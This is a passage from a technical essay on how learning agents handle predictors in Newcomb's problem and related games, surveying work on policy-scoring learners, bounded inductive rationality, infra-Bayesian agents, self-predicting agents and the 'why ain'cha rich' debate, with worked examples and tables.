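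Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the full gradient by deploying slightly different policies and comparing the rewards. They prove that this finds an optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps if a bonus for randomness outweighs the environment's response. But the bonus is part of the objective, so where the environment responds strongly, as in Newcomb's problem, the policy that counts as optimal may be much more random than the one with the highest reward.

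A learner could also compare the values of whole policies. The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) does this, and it takes one box when the predictor is accurate enough. However, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the predictor's accuracy and all the payoffs in advance.

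## Which learners do well against a predictor, and what must they assume?

An agent that compares single actions can't learn what it gains from being known to follow a good policy. It could instead try out whole policies and keep the one that earns the most.

### Scoring whole policies

In the version of Newcomb's problem that Bell and colleagues used, the transparent box holds 5, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing, and the predictor reads the learner's policy. Action-value learners drift towards two-boxing in this problem, but a policy-scoring learner compares the payoffs of whole policies. It always takes one box for a while and earns 10 per round, then always takes both and earns only 5, because the predictor leaves the opaque box empty when the policy is to take both. It then goes back to taking one box.

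The predictor has to notice the change of policy for this to work. Suppose she is one round late, so that after each switch she forecasts the old policy once more. A learner that alternates between the two policies gets these averages, by our own calculation:

| Rounds per trial | Score for one-boxing | Score for two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 9.5 | 5.5 |

If each trial lasts one round, the learner makes an extreme version of the action-value learner's mistake, because each policy's trial ends before the predictor responds to that policy. One-boxing scores higher only if each trial lasts more than four times as long as the delay in the predictor's response.

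Evolution can select between types of player even when no individual learns. In *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, Albert and Heiner (2001) match predictors at random with players of two types. "Backtrackers" take their own predictability into account when they calculate expected utility, so they take one box. Players of the other type ignore their predictability and take both boxes. The predictors forecast a player's choice by observing the player's type, and Albert and Heiner show that evolution then favours the backtrackers.

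With the payoffs above and a predictor who identifies types perfectly, backtrackers earn 10 and the others earn 5. If each type multiplies in proportion to its earnings, the ratio of backtrackers to others doubles every generation, so backtrackers who start at 1% of the population make up more than half of it after seven generations. Albert and Heiner use a causal analysis to show that the result needs no unusual causal assumptions. A causalist can accept it because a player's type influences both the choice and the prediction in the ordinary way. But the result requires that players can't disguise their type. A two-boxer who could pass for a backtracker would earn 15, and two-boxers of this kind would soon outnumber everyone else.

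An agent can also apply the same idea to its own record. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, considers an agent that faces a series of Newcomb-like problems and follows the "law of effect", repeating whichever acts were followed by high rewards in past problems with a similar structure. He shows that such an agent ends up following EDT. The proof is trivial, as he says, because the average reward that has followed an act estimates the expected reward given that act, which is what EDT maximises. The rule also avoids a problem he sees for decision theories in general, which is that nobody can test a claim about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

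Action-value learners also choose actions that have worked well, and they drift towards two-boxing only when the predictor reads their policy instead of predicting the act. This is consistent with Oesterheld's claim, because once the policy is fixed, the act gives no further evidence about the box's contents, so an EDT agent that knew its own policy would take both boxes too.

Like EDT, the law of effect leaves open which past problems are similar enough to count.

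### Hypotheses that bid for control

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, go further and define what it means to learn well when the agent's own choices may affect what its options are worth. They note that standard decision theory assumes an agent can work out every logical consequence of what it knows, including the output of its own program. They use a simplified version of Adversarial Offer to show the problem with this assumption. One option pays 1/2 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program takes the certain option on this same problem, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew its own output would know which option was better and would choose it, contradicting what it knew about its output.

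Their agent therefore doesn't deduce what its options are worth. It faces a long sequence of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1, and in each round it picks an option and estimates the reward. It also considers a list of hypotheses, which are rules that give a recommended option and a promised reward in each round. The agent "rejects" a hypothesis in any round where the promised reward is higher than the agent's own estimate. A boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) has to meet two conditions.

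*No overestimation.* In the long run, its estimates don't exceed its rewards on average:

(1/T) × Σ (estimate − reward) ≤ 0 as T grows

*Coverage.* If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must have evidence for doing so. It has to test the hypothesis by doing what the hypothesis recommends, and over the test rounds the hypothesis must fall short of its promises without limit:

Σ (reward − promise) → −∞

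Each condition is weak on its own. For example, an agent that always estimated 0 would never overestimate, however badly it chose. But if both conditions hold and a hypothesis always delivers the reward it promises, the agent can reject that hypothesis only finitely many times. From some round on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least as high as the promised reward. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, it must earn that much on average.

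In the exit game, we can rescale the payoffs so that a loss counts as 0, leaving as 1/4 and a win as 1, and start a new game after every move. One hypothesis recommends leaving and promises 1/4, which leaving always yields. So a BRIA that considers this hypothesis must earn at least 1/4 per round in the long run. If the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent can't foresee its errors, a word earns only 0.01 on average, so the agent has to leave in nearly every round. This argument doesn't use causes or conditional probabilities.

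Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction in which each hypothesis has an account. In every round, each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is smaller, and the agent follows the highest bidder. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose money and drop out of the bidding. So that none drops out for good, the algorithm also pays every hypothesis a small allowance. In one suitable scheme, hypothesis i gets 1/(n × i²) in round n. These payments shrink over time, but each hypothesis's total grows without limit.

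We can bound the number of tests in the exit game. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the hypothesis that recommends leaving is first on the list. That hypothesis receives 1 in the first round and can always bid 1/4 from then on. A hypothesis that recommends a word must therefore pay at least 1/4 to win the auction, and it gets nothing back. Over a million rounds, the allowances of all the other hypotheses add up to about 9.3, enough to win at most 37 rounds. The agent therefore says a word at most 37 times in a million rounds, though it never stops testing altogether.

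Most other work on learning with expert advice uses a different standard, which is to minimise regret. Regret is the gap between what the learner earned and what the best fixed option would have earned in the same rounds. This is causal reasoning applied to a record, because it holds the other party's moves fixed. Suppose a deterministic agent faces the simplified Adversarial Offer many times and takes the certain 1/2 in a share x of the rounds. It earns x/2 on average. Always taking the certain option would have earned 1/2, and always taking the other would seemingly have earned x, so its regret per round is

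max(1/2, x) − x/2

An agent that always takes the certain option earns 1/2, the most any agent can, but has a regret of 1/2. Regret is lowest, though still above zero, at x = 1/2, where the agent earns only 1/4. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that an agent could reduce its regret to zero using random noise that the environment can't anticipate, but they find it implausible to require rational agents to randomise. Their own criterion allows randomising but doesn't require it. If the exit game included the option of a coin that the predictor couldn't foresee, a BRIA would learn to earn at least the coin's average of 1. It also learns to value a sequence that only looks random to it, such as remote binary digits of π, at the sequence's average.

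They also conclude that BRIAs learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and generally choose as EDT recommends. They rely on a guarantee that the agent will earn at least L on average if an option pays at least L whenever the agent takes it and the agent can easily recognise this. Leaving the exit game meets this condition against any predictor. Taking one box meets it only if the box is full whenever the agent takes it alone, so the predictor has to foresee every such choice, including tests. If she knew only the agent's habits, a habitual two-boxer who tested one-boxing would find the box empty, and the guarantee wouldn't apply.

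When a BRIA plays against another learner, it is guaranteed only the payoff it could secure against the most hostile opponent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some pairs of BRIAs settle on cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each cares only about the present round. Several standard learning methods always end in defection. Other pairs of BRIAs, however, settle on much worse outcomes than cooperation.

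The guarantees also hold only in the limit. A BRIA that plays the exit game once, and never meets a similar game again, may lose any number of times before it leaves. Still, this is the clearest account so far of how an agent that keeps meeting predictors can learn from its losses that it should leave, without first settling what causes what.

### Planning for the worst case

A repair that changes CDT much less is to have a cautious buyer judge each box by the worst probability he considers possible, as Oesterheld and Conitzer mention. He declines both boxes if the first is probably empty under one of his probability distributions and the second is probably empty under another.

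The same agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Whatever probability he gives to the opaque box being full, taking both pays $1,000 more, so it also pays $1,000 more in the worst case. The proposal therefore appeals to causalists, who can avoid the loss and still take both boxes in the original puzzle.

One objection comes from some philosophers who hold that a rational agent should always accept at least one of two complementary bets. The two boxes are roughly complementary, since in the causalist's view one is full whenever the other is empty. An agent with a single distribution always accepts at least one, which is why it loses money in Adversarial Offer. The philosopher Seamus Bradley argues that agents with several distributions should not follow this rule.

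Such an agent has a more serious difficulty when it learns. Let p again be the probability of a forecast of "zero" in the exit game, so that "one" is worth 4p − 1 and "zero" is worth 3 − 4p. If the player considers every p from 0.2 to 0.8, each word is worth −0.2 in its worst case, so the player leaves. But the forecasts are easy to learn about. Suppose the player adds two imaginary forecasts to its record and counts them in whichever way is worse. Before it has recorded any real forecasts, p could be anything from 0 to 1, so the player won't play.

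Suppose the learner first plays four practice rounds at someone else's expense. It loses all four, and the forecasts are two zeros and two ones. Its range for p narrows to between 1/3 and 2/3, so each word is now worth at least 1/3, and it starts to play even though it has lost every round. It stays out only while it doesn't know how often each forecast occurs, and it has no way to record that the forecasts match its words.

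Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesianism also uses the worst case, but lets the distributions depend on the agent's policy. It is mainly meant to address a weakness of ordinary Bayesian learning, whose best guarantees require the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses. An agent can't expect to meet that requirement in a world that contains itself and other agents at least as complex. Kosoy and Appel therefore separate uncertainty that an agent can express in probabilities from "Knightian" uncertainty, where it has no basis for assigning any.

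As Aryal and colleagues set out the theory, the agent's beliefs are a set of modified distributions. Each consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and gives a plan with payoff f the value

λ × E_μ(f) + b

The agent takes the lowest value in the set as the value of the plan, and picks the plan whose lowest value is highest.

The offset matters when the agent updates its beliefs. Suppose a game may end at once with 10 points, and otherwise the player chooses between a cautious and a bold option. The player considers two distributions and can't say how likely either is:

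| | Chance of ending at once | Cautious option | Bold option |
|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 40% | 5 | 4 |
| Second distribution | 10% | 5 | 9 |

Before the game, planning to be bold has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4 under the first distribution and 9.1 under the second. Planning to be cautious has expected values of 7 and 5.5. The bold plan has the better worst case, 6.4 compared with 5.5.

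Then the game doesn't end at once. If the player discards the possibility that it could have ended, the worst cases become 4 for the bold option and 5 for the cautious one, so the player abandons its plan. An infra-Bayesian player keeps the value of that possibility as an offset, which is 4 under the first distribution and 1 under the second. It still compares 6.4 with 5.5, so it stays bold. A final rescaling doesn't affect the comparison. Keeping the offset removes one kind of disagreement between an agent's earlier and later selves, like the one that costs Monday's buyer $0.20.

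Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, for problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes. As a first check, they tested it on four bandit problems with only one distribution in its set, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian learner.

They then gave it two options with unknown and possibly changing chances of a reward, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always took the second, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It would keep doing so even if the first kept giving more reward, since an adversary might be trying to get it to switch. Its Bayesian rivals did worse in their worst case, but Aryal and colleagues had made each of them certain that each option's chance was at a particular end of its range. They acknowledge that a Bayesian who considered all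 the allowed chances equally likely would have made the same choice as their agent.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. The agent chooses a probability x of taking one box. A predictor of accuracy q reads x and forecasts one-boxing with probability

x(2q − 1) + (1 − q)

If the predictor's accuracy is q, switching from always taking both boxes to always taking only the opaque box raises the expected amount in the opaque box by 10(2q − 1) dollars but gives up the $1 in the other box. One-boxing is therefore better when q is above 0.55. At 90% accuracy, always taking one box earns $9 on average, and always taking both earns $2. The agent picked the better policy at the accuracies tested, with results averaged over 1,000 episodes.

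The experiment shows that the program works, but not that the agent can learn to take one box, because its model already contained the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Pessimism doesn't explain the result, because an agent that knows all this needs only one distribution for each policy, and any agent that scored policies by expected payoff would also take one box. Aryal and colleagues did not run CDT or EDT agents for comparison, but they argue that CDT would take both boxes and that EDT would take one for the wrong reason. An EDT agent would therefore have earned as much here as their agent did.

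### Agents that predict themselves

The designs so far, like AIXI, treat the agent's choice as an input to its model of the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose models also contain the agent. Each hypothesis describes a "universe" made up of the agent's behaviour and its environment. The agent predicts its next action along with its next observation, and updates on both.

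Because one hypothesis covers both the agent's actions and the rest of the world, the agent's action can be evidence about other parts of the world. Meulemans and colleagues expect such links because agents may have a common origin, as when a company runs several copies of the same AI model, or may have independently arrived at the same solution to a task. The agent then reasons that similar agents behave similarly in similar situations, and chooses as EDT recommends.

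They illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one agent. Suppose each copy gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the agent thinks its copy will match its choice with probability m, cooperating has an expected value of 3m and defecting has an expected value of 5 − 4m. The agent cooperates if m is above 5/7, or about 71%. An agent that took its copy's choice as fixed would defect at any value of m.

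Self-prediction also solves the problem that kept a causal agent playing forever, which was that it couldn't tell whether its word caused the forecast or both had a common cause. A self-predicting agent that gives each hypothesis a probability of 1 in 1,000 doesn't need to know which is right. Both imply that the forecast will match its word 99% of the time, so it can add their probabilities. By the rule we used before, it leaves after ten losses.

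Meulemans and colleagues prove that the predictions of such agents converge to the truth if their hypotheses include the true universe, a condition called a "grain of truth". Several such agents playing together then approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. They also prove that an agent that gives simpler universes a higher probability will always expect some similarity between itself and its environment, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description. Such an agent is inclined to treat its choices as evidence before it has any record of past play.

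In a subjective equilibrium, agents can accurately predict what actually happens and still have inaccurate beliefs about acts they have stopped taking, as with other EDT agents. The paper also defines an objective equilibrium, in which agents respond to their true similarities, but the convergence theorem doesn't guarantee convergence to it.

The grain of truth is hard to secure when agents model each other, because each agent's hypotheses have to include the others' best strategies, which depend in turn on their beliefs about the first agent. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem for a class that includes every strategy a computer could follow. It uses a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that programs can query about their own behaviour and that selects a set of mutually consistent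 answers. Meulemans and colleagues use the same device.

The agents of Wyeth and colleagues assume that the other players choose independently of them. When these agents repeatedly play a known game, they approach an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If the exit game were such a game, and the predictor gained whatever the player lost, the player would learn to choose between the two words at random, with about equal probability, and would gain about 1 per round. A predictor that is just another such agent therefore can't keep an advantage, so the player needs to leave only if the predictor has something the player lacks, such as the ability to read the player's random choices.

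### The cost of computing

All these agents need extra computation to achieve their guarantees. A BRIA's auction needs slightly more time than the slowest hypotheses it considers. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent can't cover every hypothesis computable within its own time limit. If it could, one hypothesis would run the agent's program, recommend an option the agent was not about to take, and promise the maximum reward. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis and never test it.

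A BRIA is therefore guaranteed to do well only by the standards of hypotheses simpler than itself. This guarantee is enough for the exit game, where "leave" is about the simplest possible rule, but it may not be enough where safety depends on a long calculation.

Reflective oracles require far more computation. Wyeth and colleagues show that theirs is "limit-computable", meaning a program can approximate it ever more closely, but nobody can tell at any stage how close the approximation is. Meulemans and colleagues present their universal agent as an ideal, and suggest that current AI systems resemble it insofar as a single model predicts both actions and observations.

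Policy-scoring learners have a simpler problem, which is that there can be too many policies to score. A plan for the exit game is a list of words to say before leaving, assuming each one loses. There are 2,047 plans of up to ten words and about 2.25 quadrillion of up to 50. Aryal and colleagues kept the number small by considering only problems with one state, where a policy is a set of probabilities, and by testing only some of these policies.

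A learner can group plans, for example by how many losses they allow, but it has to know in advance which differences between plans don't affect the predictor.

### What counts as a policy?

It isn't always clear where a policy begins. Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss "policy-CDT", under which an agent follows the plan that CDT would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Policy-CDT does well when the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20, because planning to refuse everything is better than planning to pay. It doesn't help in the basic Adversarial Offer, where the agent makes only one decision and has no earlier moment to plan.

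They show that policy-CDT's recommendation can depend arbitrarily on whether the agent faced an unrelated decision earlier. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans its brain on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If plans are evaluated from just before the agent's first decision, policy-CDT recommends taking one box, because a commitment made on Thursday could still have influenced the scan. Without the peppermint decision, the first decision comes after the scan, and policy-CDT recommends taking both boxes.

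They also ask what happens if the buyer's wife, who has the same beliefs and shares his bank account, makes Monday's decision. They are unsure whether the two decisions then belong to one policy.

EDT has a version of the same problem. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* distinguishes an agent that treats only its next action as evidence from one that treats its whole policy as evidence, including what it would do in situations most of which will never arise. The paper defines the second kind only for policies of limited length, because an endless policy typically has probability zero and an agent can't condition on it in the usual way. A plan to stay in the exit game until winning, however long that takes, is an endless policy.

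A BRIA largely avoids the question because it scores each round separately. But this also makes it short-sighted. It aims for the reward of the present decision and ignores any effect on later ones. If taking one box today made the predictor fill the box tomorrow, a BRIA would not count that as a reason to take one box today.

### Caution where nobody is predicting

A learner built to resist predictors may do badly in a world without them. Aryal and colleagues measured this effect in another experiment. One option pays 1 with probability 0.3 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.7, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the 0.7 option also has some chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents start with one that may be right or wrong. Regret here is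 the expected shortfall compared with someone who knows the true world.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Initial probability of a risky world | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

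In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right opinion and far better than one with the wrong opinion. A Bayesian with the wrong opinion still had a median regret of 595.2 when it explored more by acting on hypotheses drawn at random according to their probability. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, about a hundred times that of the Bayesian with the right opinion. An agent would lose that much by taking the poorer option 99 times, at 0.4 a time, so the infra-Bayesian agent seems to have avoided the better option almost completely.

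The comparison is somewhat unequal because the only wrong opinion tested was wrong by a factor of 99. A Bayesian who started at 50% would presumably have been cautious too, because with a possible loss of 1,000, even a small probability of a risky world can justify avoiding the better option.

The exit game shows the same trade-off. Suppose a player doesn't know whether its opponent guesses at random or predicts with 99% accuracy, and judges each plan by the worse case. Saying a word once and then leaving is worth 1 against the guesser and −0.96 against the predictor, and longer plans do even worse against the predictor. So the player leaves before the first round and never loses anything. But it would do this even if 99 in 100 opponents were guessers, in which case playing one round would be worth 0.98 on average. And because it never plays, it never gets the evidence that might show that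 its caution is unnecessary.

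## What can repeated trials show about a single choice?

A run of trials is evidence about a single choice only if repetition leaves the choice itself unchanged. In Newcomb's problem it often doesn't. Suppose the boxes hold the usual amounts and the predictor simply copies. She puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the player took only that box in the previous round. Taking one box now causes a full box next time. It costs the player $1,000 today and adds $1,000,000 to the next round, whatever the player does then. With a discount factor of d, a CDT player that looks ahead takes one box if

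d × $1,000,000 > $1,000

which holds whenever d is above 0.001. The player doesn't even need to be sure of another round. If it values the future as much as the present, a chance of more than 1 in 1,000 that the game will continue is enough.

Giving the predictor a longer memory changes little. Suppose she fills the box with a probability equal to the share of the last ten rounds in which the player took one box. One-boxing once then raises the chance of a full box by ten percentage points in each of the next ten rounds. At d = 0.9, this is worth about $586,000 to the player, who therefore still gives up the $1,000.

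Now suppose that the predictor examines the player anew before each round, ignores all earlier choices, and is right 99% of the time. Today's choice no longer affects any later box, so a CDT player takes both boxes every time, however patient it is. Here are the average winnings per round, leaving out the first round, for players who know how the predictor works:

| Player | Copying predictor | Fresh examination |
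|---|---|---|
| EDT, looks ahead | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| CDT, looks ahead | $1,000,000 | $11,000 |
| EDT, one round at a time | $1,000 | $990,000 |
| CDT, one round at a time | $1,000 | $11,000 |

Against the copying predictor, which bases each prediction on the player's last choice, winnings depend only on whether the player considers future rounds. An EDT player that judges each round separately remembers its last choice, so it already knows what the opaque box contains and takes both boxes. The player's decision theory alone determines its winnings against the fresh examiner. We therefore can't infer a player's theory from a long run of million-dollar wins unless we also know how the predictor works.

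A player can find out whether the predictor copies the player's previous choice or foresees the current one by taking both boxes once after a run of one-boxing, then going back to one-boxing. A predictor that copies will fill the opaque box in the round when the player takes both, and leave it empty in the next round. One that foresees the choice will do the opposite.

### Is it still Newcomb's problem?

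Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, uses the difference between one round and many to explain why people disagree about Newcomb's problem. David Lewis had shown that it can be modelled as a prisoner's dilemma in which taking one box corresponds to cooperating. In game theory, defecting is rational in a single dilemma, but cooperating can be rational if the game continues indefinitely. Schmidt-Petri concludes that causalists are right about a single Newcomb choice, that one-boxers are right about an indefinite series, and that Nozick's description of the problem fits both cases.

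A causalist can accept this advice and still deny that the series repeats the original problem. Schwarz argues this for prisoner's dilemmas, using a player who is convinced that her opponent plays tit-for-tat and so will cooperate in the round after she does. She earns $1,005 in total if she cooperates until the penultimate round, but $510 if she always defects. In a true prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better whatever the other player is like, so a player who wants the largest total here isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. The copying predictor also plays tit-for-tat, and taking both boxes isn't better overall.

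In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has Chloe, a two-boxer, give the same reply to Erica, a one-boxer. Chloe would reconsider if taking one box caused the predictor to expect one-boxing next time, but that would be a different choice, because it would have different effects. If her choices have no such effect, the predictor could have made all the predictions before the first round. The total in the boxes would then already be settled, and Chloe would lose each $1,000 she left behind. Neal reports that the philosopher J. L. Mackie considered repeated play in 1977 and thought it was against the spirit of the problem.

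### A record of many people and a record of one

To avoid these complications, we can collect a record from many people who each choose once. Neal describes a Newcomb problem that would provide such a record and that Neal thinks people could stage today. The predictor sorts participants by ordinary facts, such as whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course or are under 180 cm tall. She also needs to know how often people of each kind take one box. Asking them what they would do hypothetically would be unreliable, so Neal imagines an unscrupulous predictor who first tests people with a fake version of the game, perhaps bribing others to testify to her accuracy.

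In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. The predictor predicts that everyone in the smaller group will take one box, as will a random 13.9% of the larger group. Her predictions are correct for 77% of both one-boxers and two-boxers. By our calculation, one-boxers average about $770,000 and two-boxers about $231,000.

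Suppose one person could play many times, and the predictor kept using the same two groups. The box would be full every time for a member of the smaller group and in 13.9% of rounds for a member of the larger group, regardless of what they chose. Either player would earn $1,000 more per round by taking both boxes, and could discover this by varying their choices. An EDT player would discover it too and switch to two-boxing.

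So the record of many people contains a correlation that the record of any one person lacks. This is consistent with EDT, because on a first visit, participants who don't know their group can treat their own choice as evidence about it, and after many visits they have better evidence. Neal's conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem exclude participants who know that much about their group.

The exit game can distinguish these cases better. A predictor who knew only the player's group would match a player who kept changing words about half the time. If she still matches 99 words in 100, she must be tracking something that changes with the player's choices. A long run of losses with varied words is therefore better evidence about the player's own case than any number of other people's losses.

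### "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have long cited their winnings as an argument. Suppose Erica one-boxes and Chloe two-boxes, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. One-boxers then average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. Erica claims that Chloe could foresee being poorer on average, not that she was unlucky on one occasion, and that imagining a long series merely makes this easier to see. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, likewise hold that the argument has force because people can know in advance that the acts EDT recommends have the better return.

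In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". The philosopher James Joyce later gave an influential version of this reply. As Oesterheld and Conitzer summarise it, CDT makes the best of the agent's situation, in which the contents of the box are fixed, and EDT doesn't.

We can see what each side is counting by sorting Erica and Chloe's fellow players:

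| Players counted | One-boxers' average | Two-boxers' average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Those with a full opaque box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Those with an empty opaque box | $0 | $1,000 |

Nobody disputes these numbers. Erica compares the averages for everyone, while Chloe compares people who had the same money in front of them. More rounds would make the averages more precise but wouldn't settle which comparison should guide a choice.

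Lewis found that causalists can't answer EDT by saying that any theory could suffer this misfortune if a predictor decided to reward whatever it calls irrational. Suppose a predictor announces that she will leave a million for anyone she expects to choose against EDT's advice. If EDT advised taking both boxes, taking one would be a sign of the million, so EDT would advise taking one. If it advised taking one, taking both would be a sign of the million, so it would advise taking both. EDT can't rate the options equally either, because the predictor leaves no million in a tie, and taking both would then be better by $1,000. So nobody can make such an announcement truthfully and be believed. Lewis regretfully called the dispute a standoff, since two-boxers can consistently dismiss the riches of one-boxers as irrelevant and one-boxers can consistently disagree.

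However, EDT's followers need a similar excuse if both boxes are transparent. They take both boxes whatever they see, so a good predictor leaves them only the $1,000. Schwarz points out that FDT's followers generally find $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other. Erica says it is unfair to compare her with a man who saw the $1,000,000 and took only that box, because he had different evidence and so faced a different choice. Chloe likewise thinks it unfair to compare people who had different amounts in front of them. An argument that counted only final winnings would favour FDT over both women's theories.

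Frank Arntzenius offered a case in which CDT bettors do better on average than EDT bettors. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. As Schwarz explains, EDT recommends the Red Sox whatever she tells you, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. CDT recommends the Yankees. On average, the EDT bettor loses $0.70 per bet and the CDT bettor gains $0.70.

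Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages the returns over the wrong set of acts. To illustrate the second objection, they could point out that among people who hear that they will win, those who bet on the Red Sox do better, and the same is true among people who hear that they will lose. CDT bettors do better overall because they hear nine times as often that they will win. This is a fair defence of EDT, but it closely resembles Chloe's defence of two-boxing, which was that her rivals were only luckier in what the predictor had arranged for them.

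### When the player could have walked away

Lewis's reply explains why a two-boxer fails to become rich, but not why a player becomes poorer. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a CDT agent who realises the opaque box will be empty won't pay more than $1,000 to play Newcomb's problem, so he needn't lose money by playing.

In the exit game, staying makes the player poorer, although leaving is free. The predictor doesn't set aside money for players who leave, and a player who stays could have won the prize by saying the other word. A causalist therefore can't attribute the losses to poorer opportunities.

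The Yankees example shows how much the option to decline a bet matters. If people may decline after hearing how a bet would turn out, an EDT bettor bets on the Red Sox when the news is good and declines when it is bad. It then gains $0.20 on average instead of losing $0.70, though it still earns less than a CDT bettor who always bets on the Yankees.

Chloe eventually adopts a standard that a causalist could apply even to the exit game. She stops comparing final winnings and asks how much each choice "squanders", meaning how much more the people who made it would have won, on average, by choosing the other option. In Gallow's envelope game, a player can take a certain $20 or an envelope in which a 90% accurate predictor has put $100 if she expected the player to take the $20. People who choose the uncertain envelope average $10 when they could have had $20, so they squander $10. People who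 take the $20 squander $70, because the envelope would have given them $90 on average. Chloe therefore recommends the uncertain envelope, even though people who choose it win half as much on average. She compares people who take the $20 to an heir who invests badly and is still rich.

We can apply this standard to a version of the exit game with a single word, where the player says "one" or leaves and the predictor is 99% accurate. (Gallow uses a slightly different theory when there are three or more options.)

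| Choice | Average result | What the alternative would have earned | Squandered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "one" | −0.96 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Leave | 0 | 2.96 | 2.96 |

Under Chloe's standard, the player should say "one" in every game. After 100 games the player has lost 96 on average and can truthfully say that it squandered less than those who left. So the causalist reply still holds when players can leave for free, but it is much less attractive. Chloe's comparison with an heir also fails here, because the 2.96, like the money in Adversarial Offer, is available only to players who won't try to take it.

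### The first round

A player that accepts track records as evidence still has no track record of its own at the start. Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy discussed this difficulty in forum comments. Their example was "agent simulates predictor", a problem in which the agent can compute much more than the predictor. An agent that calculates the forecast before choosing will regard the contents of the box as settled and take both boxes. But even a weak predictor can foresee this and will leave the box empty.

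Kosoy and Demski disagreed about whether an agent that cares very little about later rounds should take both boxes. Kosoy held that it should, because the first round matters more to it than the larger rewards one-boxing would bring later. Demski agreed if the predictor starts with a fixed or random guess and improves only by watching. He doubted that impatience could justify taking both boxes if the predictor is likely to be right from the start, because an agent of the one-boxing type would then earn more in the first round too.

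Kosoy asked how the agent could learn that the predictor gets the first round right. If it learned this by meeting many predictors one after another, then, like AIXI in her earlier example, it would learn to take one box without any special theory. She added that an agent with far more computing power than the predictor could work out the forecast and do the opposite, so it was odd to assume that the predictor would be accurate.

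Demski answered that the agent could make itself unpredictable in this way but has no reason to. He also thought that a predictor could predict the first round well without observing earlier ones. If she has the agent's source code, she can learn from calculations about very similar cases. The agent can learn in the same way, and Demski suggested that it spend the first part of its thinking time practising on smaller problems of the same kind, treating each one as complete in itself. It could then notice that it does better if it sometimes decides early, while the predictor can still follow its reasoning, and refines its probabilities afterwards.

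Kosoy found this fairly reasonable and proposed a way for a learner to arrive at it in repeated play. Before each round, the predictor sees the agent's current state and tries to simulate it. This works unless the agent runs a program that requires too much computation for the predictor to simulate, in which case the predictor might assume the worst. Without understanding the predictor in detail, the agent can then learn the simple rule that if it avoids such programs and takes one box, the box will be full.

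This narrows their disagreement but doesn't remove it. Kosoy's learner still needs rounds to learn the rule. Demski's agent uses practice problems instead, so we have to assume that success in practice carries over to the real case. That assumption seems reasonable when the agent has the predictor's source code, as Demski supposed, but much less reasonable for a player offered two boxes by a stranger.

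### Judging agents by the long run

Kosoy said that she is always interested in how an agent does as its discount factor approaches 1. The agents she studies start out ignorant, and a very impatient agent has no time to learn. Suppose an agent needs 20 rounds to learn the right choice. We can calculate how much of the total weight of an endless series falls on those rounds:

| Discount factor | Weight of the first 20 rounds |
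|---|---|
| 0.9 | 88% |
| 0.99 | 18% |
| 0.999 | 2% |

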